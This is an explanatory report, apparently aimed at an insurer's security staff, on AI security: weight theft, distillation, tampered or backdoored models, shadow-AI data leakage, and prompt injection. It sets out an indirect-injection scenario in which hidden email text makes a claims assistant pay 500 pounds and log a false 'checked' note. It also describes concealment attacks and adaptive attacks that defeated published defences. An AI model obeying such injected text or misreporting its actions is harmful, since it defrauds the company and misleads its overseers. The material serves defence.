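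Network limits also don't stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and walking out, and a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. RAND's security levels therefore include searching the premises for unauthorised devices.

### Protecting the know-how

Laboratories also have methods worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

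Someone who steals a model's weights has one working model immediately. A stolen training method is useful only to those with computers, data and skilled engineers, but a rival laboratory could use it to improve every model it builds afterwards. The RAND team therefore considers some insights more strategically valuable than any single model.

Insights are also harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. The traffic limit that delays the transfer of a trillion-parameter model by 93 days would delay a two-page description by a twentieth of a second.

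Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes and define five insight security levels, which match the same five classes of attacker. The main defence is compartmentalisation, so each person sees only the part of the work they need. This disrupts daily work more than locking up a file does, because researchers make progress by talking to each other. The top two levels can involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. A laboratory may reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its insights.

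### Copying a model without breaking in

Anyone who can send questions to a model can learn something about its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20.

To choose its next token, a model first computes an internal list of numbers, perhaps a few thousand long. Its final layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 scores. Because the scores all come from a much shorter list, they can't all vary independently. The researchers collected scores from many different prompts and used linear algebra to count the independent numbers behind them, which gave the length of the internal list. With further calculation, they recovered the final layer itself, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's output.

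This attack stole actual weights through a public interface, but only a small share of them. In a trillion-parameter model with an internal list of 10,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final layer would hold a billion parameters, a thousandth of the total. The method relied on detailed information about token scores, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack.

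Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which copies the other model's behaviour without taking its weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a competitor does it in breach of the provider's terms.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, also includes illicit distillation. The only misuse case in it that involved Anthropic's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos, was a distillation case. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common distillation is. Anthropic also has a commercial interest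 in describing the practice as theft.

A fault in a provider's service can make distillation cheaper. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is useful for training a rival because it contains the steps as well as the result. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported that security researchers at Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another. They showed that the method was possible, but not that a competitor had used it.

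Providers can make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning, limiting each account's queries and looking for accounts that behave alike. RAND includes a limit per set of credentials in SL3, but an attacker can get around it by opening thousands of accounts. No provider can prevent distillation completely, because customers pay for the same answers that a distiller collects. An ordinary company is more likely to encounter distillation as a restriction in its contract. If the insurer wanted to fine-tune its own model on the hosted model's replies, it should first check whether the provider's terms allow it.

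### What an ordinary company has to protect

A model can memorise parts of the text it learns from. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 and recovered hundreds of passages word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Their method did not require access to the weights, and someone who stole them could run the same kind of search with no limit on the number of attempts.

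Fine-tuning can add to the risk, because a company often trains on the same small set of sensitive records several times. At the insurer, a claimant's diagnosis could end up in the weights. The insurer can control who opens a claim file, but it can't set separate permissions for something the model has memorised, so anyone allowed to use the model might be able to extract the diagnosis.

The safest course is to remove names, bank details and medical facts before training. The model can still retrieve the current facts of a claim from a database with its own access controls. The fine-tuned weights need the same protection as the most sensitive record used to train them.

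A company that downloads a model faces the risk that someone may have tampered with the file. Some older model files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a computer opens the file, so a malicious file can take over the machine before anyone uses the model. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The newer safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of them, so opening the file doesn't run code.

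It doesn't show that the weights are trustworthy. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model to give a false answer about the first person on the moon but otherwise behave normally. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name that differed from the real developer's by one letter. A tampered claims model could likewise pass every test and still approve any claim containing a certain phrase.

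A company can reduce this risk by downloading the weights from the developer's verified account, checking the file against the developer's published fingerprint and running it first on an isolated machine. A matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the one the developer released, so the company still has to trust the developer. That remaining risk is a good reason to keep the payment limit outside the model, where tampered weights can't change it.

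### Do strong open-weight models make theft matter less?

If anyone can download a model that is nearly as good, a stolen one may be worth little. Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

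Copying the trillion-parameter model at 1 megabit a second would, by coincidence, also take 93 days. A thief who started copying the best public model at that speed might finish just as an open-weight model caught up with it. So a traffic limit can be useful even if it never stops a theft, as long as the stolen model loses value quickly.

Other measurements give a somewhat wider gap. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months in September. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be a better guide to what a thief would gain.

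The argument holds up well for everyday business use. An insurer that wants a cheap model for sorting emails has no reason to buy a stolen one, and a criminal who wants help with phishing letters can probably use a free one. The argument is weaker for the most dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). That estimate came from a competitor and may already be out of date, but even a few months' lead could be very valuable to a state planning a cyberattack.

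Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The most attractive target is probably an unreleased model, whose lead over open-weight models is longer than any public comparison can show.

The argument is also somewhat circular. Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, is one of the companies Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. If the accusation is right, the gap between open-weight and closed models is small partly because closed models are easy to copy, and better protection might widen it.

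Open-weight models therefore reduce the value of stealing an ordinary model, but do little to reduce the value of stealing an unreleased one. They don't reduce the value of stealing a model that a company has fine-tuned on its claimants' records, since no public download contains those records.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so developers can choose their own measures, but they must follow what they publish or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. They have to report the theft of weights to the state only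 if it leads to death or injury.

The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders, a standard close to RAND's SL3. The code's measures include a register of every place that holds the weights, encryption, restricted interfaces, checks on staff and outside security reviews. Developers must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the loss of the weights, within five days.

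The code reflects part of the argument about open-weight models by exempting a model from these security commitments if a more capable one is already available for download.

Neither set of rules covers an insurer that rents a model or fine-tunes one on a small scale, but data protection law may. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The board's opinions don't bind a British insurer, but British data protection law is derived from the EU's. If claimants' details could be recovered from stolen weights, the insurer might have to treat the theft as a personal data breach, and it would normally have 72 hours to tell the regulator.

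## How does company data leave through employees' use of AI tools?

Most company data that leaves through AI tools does so because employees type, paste or upload it while doing ordinary work. Data also leaks through shared links and connected apps, and internal assistants can show employees files they weren't meant to find. A business contract with an AI provider limits how long the provider keeps the data and whether it trains on it, but the provider still receives the data.

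### One claim file, from clipboard to provider

Suppose a claims handler at the insurer has to write a difficult letter to someone who slipped on a wet floor. The handler pastes the whole claim file, including a medical report and bank details, into a personal ChatGPT account. The insurer hasn't approved that account, so this is shadow AI.

When an employee copies company text to paste into an AI chat, Windows keeps an extra copy on their computer if clipboard history is on. It stores the last 25 items copied and can sync them to the employee's other devices. Once the text is in the chat window, a browser extension with enough permissions can read it too. Nearly 75% of AI browser extensions request high or critical permissions, according to Akamai, a company that sells network and security services.

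Encryption then hides the text from others on the network. The insurer can still read the text if it runs an inspection proxy, a server that decrypts, checks and re-encrypts staff's web traffic. The proxy's logs may hold another copy of the medical report.

The provider stores the text in the account's chat history. Anyone who gets into the account can read it, and authorised staff at the provider may see it when they investigate abuse or answer a support request. If the handler leaves the insurer, the handler keeps the account. The insurer can't delete the chat and may never learn that it exists.

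How long the provider keeps the text, and whether it may train on it, depends on the type of account. These were OpenAI's main terms in 2025:

| Type of account | Could OpenAI train on the text? | How long did OpenAI normally keep it? | Did the 2025 court order cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal (Free, Plus or Pro) | Yes, unless the user opted out | Until the user deleted it, then up to 30 days | Yes |
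| Enterprise | Not by default | For a period the customer chose | No |
| Programming interface (API) | Not by default | Usually up to 30 days | Yes |
| API with zero retention | Not by default | Only while producing the reply, with narrow exceptions | No |

Other providers have different terms, and those terms change. In 2025, Anthropic began keeping personal users' chats for up to five years if the users allowed training on them. Deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

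The court order came from a copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September. In January 2026, a district judge upheld a further order that OpenAI give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A pasted claim file could have ended up in the preserved logs even though neither the insurer nor the claimant had any part in the dispute. With names and account numbers removed, the file may still contain a distinctive description of someone's injury.

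Pasting the same file into an approved enterprise account is much safer, because the insurer has a contract that restricts training on the data and its administrators can control retention. But the provider still receives bank details that the letter didn't require, and colleagues may see them if the handler works in a shared project.

### Links, connected apps and internal assistants

The handler might send a colleague a link to the conversation instead of copying out the letter. If the link is public, anyone who has it can open the conversation. In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations through Google. The users had ticked an option that let search engines list the conversations, though some probably didn't understand what it did. OpenAI removed the option, but removing a link doesn't delete copies people have already made.

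Employees don't need to paste documents into a chatbot if they connect it to their mailbox or shared drive through an app. Once an employee grants access, the chatbot can fetch documents whenever a prompt seems to call for them. The app may request access to the entire drive when it needs only one folder, and its access often continues until someone revokes it.

Sometimes the connection to an AI tool comes with software the company already uses. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations. Several described suppliers switching on AI features in approved products before anyone had assessed the risk. A company that keeps a list of approved products could miss this change because the product's name stays the same.

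Internal assistants can leak data without sending it outside the company. Many of them search with the permissions of the person asking. Suppose someone at the insurer saved a spreadsheet of salaries years ago in a folder that every employee could open. Few people would have found it by browsing, but an employee who asks the assistant what claims managers earn may now get the answer in seconds. This can happen even when the assistant applies permissions correctly, because the folder's permissions were too broad.

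Some companies connect an AI assistant to their data through one account with broad access. The assistant can then show a junior employee anything that account can open, unless the software checks the employee's own permissions before answering.

### Measured leaks

Netskope, which sells software for monitoring companies' cloud traffic, analysed usage data from some of its customers between June 2025 and July 2026. Out of every 10,000 AI alerts, 8,752 concerned sensitive data going to an AI application against company policy (Lagonsin, 2026, *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging*). Another 924 concerned an AI service returning information that the user or agent wasn't authorised to see, and 129 concerned attempts at prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules).

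Regulated data, which includes personal, financial and health records, made up 35% of the violations involving data sent out. Source code made up another 35%, other intellectual property 20%, and passwords and keys 10%. The insurer's handlers would mostly add to the violations involving regulated data, while its programmers would add to those involving code and passwords.

The average organisation had 31 cases a week of AI returning unauthorised information, up from 12 a year earlier. Netskope linked the rise to the spread of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to data and tools. But Lagonsin also reports that the average number of prompts rose from 1,498 to 4,731 a week, so cases per thousand prompts fell from about 8 to 6.6. Heavier use could therefore explain the whole increase, although an agent may fetch data several times after a single prompt.

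These alerts record breaches of rules the customers set themselves. A company with stricter rules will get more alerts, and an alert doesn't show that anyone misused the data. Netskope's customers have paid for monitoring, so they may not be typical. Oversharing inside these companies could be worse than the count suggests, because software may not raise an alert about a salary spreadsheet that every employee technically has permission to open.

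Much of the traffic goes through accounts that employers don't control. Netskope found that 30% of workplace AI users used only personal AI applications, and another 14% used both personal and company-managed ones. Akamai found that 47% of conversations ran through personal identities. A further 14% used a work email address attached to a personal licence, which looks official but doesn't let the company control how long data is retained. The usage data in Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) came from LayerX, which sells browser security.

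The US telecoms company Verizon reported a higher share in its 2026 breach report, which combines evidence from many investigators and security companies. It found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on work devices, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). Shadow AI had become the third most common non-malicious insider action that Verizon detected, and its share had quadrupled in a year. The three studies counted different people and activities, so they can't give one reliable percentage. In all three, personal accounts were common even on company equipment.

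LayerX's data also shows that staff use AI unevenly. The average user had 36 conversations, half had 12 or fewer, and the top 5% had at least 144. A CISO with little time could learn a lot by asking that top 5% what they paste into AI tools.

#### What leaks cost

IBM's annual study estimates the cost of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted it with IBM's sponsorship, covering 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Shadow AI incidents rose from 20% to 43%, and their average cost rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The average breach of any kind cost $4.99 million.

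Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, but it is probably a share of the organisations surveyed, as the previous year's 20% was, according to ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*. Either way, every organisation in the study had already suffered a breach, so an ordinary company can't use the figure to estimate how likely shadow AI is to cause one.

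The cost comparison also has limits. Nearly half of the shadow AI incidents involved lost or compromised data, but many did not. Companies with a lot of shadow AI may also have weak security elsewhere, which could raise the cost of any breach.

### BlackFog's 47%

BlackFog, which sells software to stop data theft, announced in November 2026 that 47% of security leaders had experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools (McCague, 2026, *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools*). The figure comes from a survey BlackFog paid for, which covered 400 IT security decision-makers, half in Britain and half in the United States, at firms with more than 500 employees (Mitchell, 2026, *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*).

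The 47% is the share of people who reported an exposure, about 188 of the 400. It doesn't measure the number of incidents or lost records, and "exposure" could mean anything from one pasted phone number to a whole customer database. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

BlackFog also found that 77% of respondents who reported an exposure said it involved a company-approved tool. They number about 145, or 36% of the full sample. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes the 77% as a share of incidents, but it is a share of respondents, and a respondent whose company had ten incidents would still count once. Some of these exposures may also have involved unapproved tools.

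The 77% may partly reflect heavier use of approved tools, and a company is more likely to notice a leak through a tool it monitors, so the figure doesn't show that approved tools are more dangerous than unapproved ones. Calling a tool "approved" also doesn't show which kind of account an employee used. In an earlier survey of 2,000 people, BlackFog (2026) found that 34% used free versions of company-approved AI tools. Someone using a free version might truthfully say that the company had approved ChatGPT, while pasting data into an account that the company's contract didn't cover.

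Another reason to doubt the 47% is that only 48% of respondents said they could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. Many of the others would have no good way to know whether an exposure had happened, so the true share could be higher. The 47% is useful as a measure of how many security leaders know of at least one leak, but it is a poor guide to how much data leaks.

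### Controls and their gaps

In BlackFog's survey, 98% of respondents had an AI usage policy, but 35% said no technical controls enforced their written rules on what staff mustn't put in a prompt.

#### Contracts and zero retention

A business contract can bar the provider from training on prompts, limit how long it keeps them and set out who may read them, but it covers only the accounts and services it names. The company also has to trust the provider to comply. Markovic reports that Loukides doubts providers will, because they want training data so badly that some have bought failing startups to get it. This doubt is a reason to ask for audits and penalties, but it isn't evidence that a provider has broken its terms.

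Zero retention gives stronger protection, since a provider can't later lose, train on or hand over text it hasn't kept. It also rules out features that need stored text, such as chat history. It covers only the provider's copy, so the medical report still remains elsewhere if the insurer's own software logs every prompt or a connected search service keeps the queries.

#### Software that looks for sensitive data

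Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects text or files and warns the user, blocks the transfer or records it. The simplest kind matches patterns. It might detect British bank details by looking for a six-digit sort code near an eight-digit account number. It can also test possible payment card numbers with a checksum, a calculation that nine out of ten random numbers of the right length fail. More elaborate products compare text with fingerprints of known documents or look for a confidentiality label.

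Pattern matching works well on bank details because they have a fixed form, but it fails when someone rephrases sensitive information. "The baker on Mill Lane hasn't worked since his breakdown" reveals details of a person's health without an account number or the name of an illness. Software that uses a language model to judge meaning can catch some of these sentences, but it will also stop harmless ones, and staff who see too many false warnings learn to ignore them.

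Copying and pasting gets around data loss prevention (DLP) systems designed to inspect files, as Akamai points out. Somebody also has to decide which DLP events matter, and one organisation in the Australian study had more than 1,300 in a month, according to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues.

#### Browser controls

A managed browser or extension can check text before it leaves the computer and detect which account the employee is signed in to. It could let the handler use the insurer's ChatGPT workspace while blocking pastes into a personal account. This controls the use of free accounts better than a list of approved websites does.

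Browser controls stop working when the employee switches to an unmanaged browser, a desktop application or a phone. One of the Australian interviewees noted that people can always photograph the screen. A determined employee will get past the controls, but most of the people in these studies were trying to finish a task, and a timely warning may be enough to stop them.

#### File permissions

The main remedy for internal assistants is to correct file permissions. The insurer can remove company-wide access from old folders, make sharing links expire and keep sensitive sites out of the assistant's search until someone has reviewed them. This takes time because a large company may have millions of files, many with no current owner. Labels can help, but only once someone has applied them.

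The assistant's software can also fail to apply the rules, even when data is labelled correctly. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a bug had let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential, despite DLP rules meant to exclude them. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the bug did not give them access to other people's mail.

### Models that run on a laptop

An employee can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model on a laptop. Netskope found that 41% of organisations used Ollama, a program for doing this. Summarising the claim file locally can keep it much more confidential than pasting it into a personal account.

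Network monitoring can't detect the prompts an employee gives to a model running on their laptop, because those prompts never cross the network. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Jayachander Reddy Kandakatla recommends checking the laptop for large model files, programs such as Ollama and bursts of activity in the graphics processor. These signs show that someone is running a model, but not what they asked it.

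The insurer would therefore have no record of a medical report passing through an unapproved model, and the program might save the conversation in an unprotected file on the laptop. Ollama also offers models that run on remote servers, so finding it on a laptop doesn't prove that the data stayed on that laptop. The insurer could supply approved software and a model it has checked, require disk encryption and turn off remote models.

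### Bans or approved tools?

Only one of the 27 organisations in the Australian study reported no shadow AI, and it credited early and comprehensive blocking. This is the study's best argument for a ban. Leaders at the other organisations described shadow AI as common. Approved tools had reduced it without replacing it, because people were already used to the unapproved tools and some found the approved ones less capable.

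That one success is hard to interpret. Blocking AI tools on company equipment also stops the company from seeing what staff do on their phones, so "none observed" might mean that staff rarely use the tools or that the company can't see them doing so. Several interviewees gave this as their reason for monitoring instead of banning. One told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that if staff don't get tools, "they'll find a way to get the tools". But the researchers interviewed managers, who may not know what frontline staff do.

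Netskope's telemetry lends some support to the case for approved tools. Shadow AI fell as companies introduced managed tools, then levelled off around March 2026 and began to rise slowly again. Lagonsin reports that some companies seem to be restricting personal tools without moving all their staff to approved ones. These companies take on the drawbacks of a ban while leaving employees with a reason to evade it.

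Clear rules seem to help as well. In O'Reilly's survey, where leakage ranked among the top concerns, 17% of respondents at companies with a comprehensive policy said shadow AI was widespread. At companies with only a basic policy, 35% said so, about the same as at companies with no policy, according to Markovic. The groups were small. A company that writes a thorough policy probably also buys better tools and trains its staff, so the policy may explain only part of the difference. Respondents who helped write the policy may also be inclined to think it works.

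The evidence favours supplying a good approved tool first and then blocking personal accounts on company devices. None of these studies measured how much data left a company before and after a ban, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The insurer could start with the handler's letter, because an approved assistant that removes bank details automatically and drafts a decent reply would leave handlers little reason to open a personal account. For medical records, where one leak could do serious harm, a strict block is reasonable even if it leads a few people to use their phones instead.

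## How does prompt injection work, and how often does it succeed?

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one sequence of text, and nothing outside the model enforces the difference between them. In developers' tests from 2026, the best-protected models resisted more than 99% of individual attempts. But researchers who tailored their attacks to each defence defeated all 12 defences they examined in 2025, so a company should expect some attacks to succeed.

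### One sequence of text

When a claimant's email arrives, the wrapper combines it with the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the claim file into a single input. The model predicts its reply one token at a time from all of it, so the insurer's rule against discussing other customers and the claimant's sentence about a ruined carpet go through the same calculation.

Most systems use special markers to show where the system prompt ends and the next message begins, and developers train the model to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and their effect depends on what the model has learned. The payment system rejects anything above 500 pounds because a line of code compares two numbers, but no line of code can check whether the model is treating a sentence in an email as an order.

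In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), illustrated the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* with a CV containing a hidden instruction for a recruiter's system to approve it for interview. The model may act on that instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV only for assessment.

Security staff often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language that most business databases use. Suppose the insurer's website lets visitors search for a claim by surname. If the site is badly written, it pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can change the command and might be able to download every claim.

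Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the database a command with a blank where the surname goes, and the database interprets the command before filling in the blank. It then only compares the visitor's text with the stored surnames, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command. SQL injection peaked around 2010, according to David C, and is now rare on websites because developers adopted safer methods.

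Nobody has found an equivalent of the blank for language models. The assistant has to interpret an email to handle it, and in doing so it may follow an instruction in the email. Honest emails often contain instructions too. A claimant might write, "Please ignore my last message, the repair came to £320, and use my new bank account." The assistant should correct the amount and probably have someone check the new account. A rule against acting on anything in an email would make the assistant useless.

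David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that they are confused deputies that nobody can fully fix, and advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the hostile instructions. If the insurer put its assistant in a chat window on its website, for example, a claimant could try to persuade it to break the insurer's rules. In indirect injection, the instructions are in material the model reads, such as a fraudster's email to the claims assistant. An honest claimant could also pass them on unknowingly by forwarding a repair quote in which a dishonest builder has hidden them.

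Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaking, where a user works against the model's designer (for example, to get advice on making a weapon), from prompt injection, where an outsider works against the user. A model can be very good at refusing harmful requests and still be easy to hijack, because a hijacker often wants something that would normally be harmless, such as approval of a 500-pound payment, which is part of the claims assistant's job.

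The independent researcher Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, as VentureBeat notes. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described the indirect form when developers were starting to connect models to web pages and email.

### A malicious email to the claims assistant

An attack on the claims assistant might go like this:

1. A fraudster submits a small claim by email and adds a passage meant for the AI system, perhaps in white type. A claims handler who opens the email sees nothing unusual, but the software passes the text to the model without its colour.
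2. The model usually treats the passage as part of what the claimant wrote and carries on. If the attack works, the passage changes what the model does next, for example because it resembles a routine step in processing a claim.
3. The model requests a payment of 500 pounds, and the payment system accepts the request, since the amount is within the limit and the assistant's credentials are valid.
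4. The model adds an ordinary-looking note to the claim file, saying that it has checked and paid the claim.

The payment request would appear in the logs, but it would look like all the others unless someone compared it with the email. The insurer might discover the fraud months later in an audit, or not at all.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a contest in which attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and keep its final message from revealing it. Concealment matters because most people read only that final message. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker hides text in a marketing email to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

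### Defences in and around the model

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks an email or web page. They show it many conflicts between sources and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. OpenAI also uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find injections that work, and trains its models to resist them while still completing the user's task. This training makes a model less likely to follow a hostile instruction, but the model may still follow one.

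The company that builds the application can mark untrusted text. For example, it might put each email between labels and tell the model to treat the text between them only as information, or repeat the user's request after the email. David C says such marking can make attacks harder. But attackers can write text that looks like the labels or like a message from a more trusted source. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, such imitations were among the attacks that carried over best from one model to another.

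A third defence is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads incoming text and flags probable attacks. It works better than a list of banned phrases, which an attacker can evade by rewording, but it also flags innocent messages. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 emails a month, of which 10 contain an injection, and its classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest emails. It will flag 9 attacks and about 100 honest emails. Staff can check 109 emails a month, but if the insurer makes the classifier more sensitive to catch the tenth attack, false alarms may rise sharply.

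Together, these defences can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that connects a model to its own tools should therefore check whether a published rate reflects safeguards that its deployment will lack.

### Attackers who adapt

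Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences. Ten dealt mainly with prompt injection and two with jailbreaking. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed set of known attacks or with general-purpose attack software that wasn't designed to beat the particular defence being tested.

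The researchers instead attacked each defence repeatedly, using the results of each round to improve the next. Their automated methods generated candidate attacks, ran them against the defended model, scored how close each came to working, and started the next round from the best ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising attacks. In another, the attacking model learned from the scores. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

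These are some of the results for prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to set trusted and untrusted text apart | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96%, against 2% for fixed attacks |
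| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a classifier to flag attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a classifier to flag attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

One of these, MELON, runs the model again after the normal run, with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the model tries to make the same payment when nobody has asked it to handle a claim, the instruction must have come from the material. An attacker who knows about the second run can write text that takes effect only in the first. The automated search also found such attacks by chance, without being given that information.

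A fixed test mostly contains attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers may have trained their defence on the same or similar attacks, so a good score shows little more than that the defence recognises them. An attacker can try unlimited wordings and needs only one that works. Each failed attempt also gives the attacker information about the defence, which usually stays the same until someone updates it.

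Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether the defences could be broken, so they gave their attackers generous resources. They set no tight limit on computing power, and they let the automated attacks see how confident each classifier was that a text was hostile. A fraudster writing to the insurer would see only whether the money arrived. The 95% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a real email would succeed. This objection applies less to the contest, whose participants had limited information and feedback. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

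The researchers still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. An insurer probably receives more copied attacks than original ones, so a classifier may well be worth having even if an expert could get past it.

### Measured success rates

The best public data comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In the round that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools such as email and shopping systems, compared with 2.5% against coding agents.

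Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could try as often as they liked. A fraudster wouldn't normally know the names of the insurer's tools or what was in its system prompt, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that have only one turn to work. But the rates average over beginners, experiments and half-finished ideas, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert would probably succeed more often than average.

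Those models are now about a year old, and newer ones do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on safety tests the company ran before releasing the model in September. Indirect injection succeeded in 0.21% of attacks on Astra, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct injection already succeeded less often, in about 0.05% of attacks on Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The attacks came from GPT-Red, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so the test may overstate how well the model would resist attackers who use other methods.

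Astra also faced 1,810 attacks selected from two rounds of Gray Swan's contest in early 2026. The estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the earlier contest was the rate for a single attempt, so Astra did far better. Contestants had written these attacks months before OpenAI released Astra, and nobody adapted them to its responses.

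Anthropic's recent results are also mostly encouraging. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released on 1 September, called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, although Opus 5.5 was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

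The security vendor PromptArmor reports successful attacks even on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, using attacks based on ones seen in practice. PromptArmor sells help with AI risk, so it benefits from alarming results. Long tasks are still worth testing, because an agent that reads more documents gives an attacker more places to hide an instruction.

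#### A score of zero

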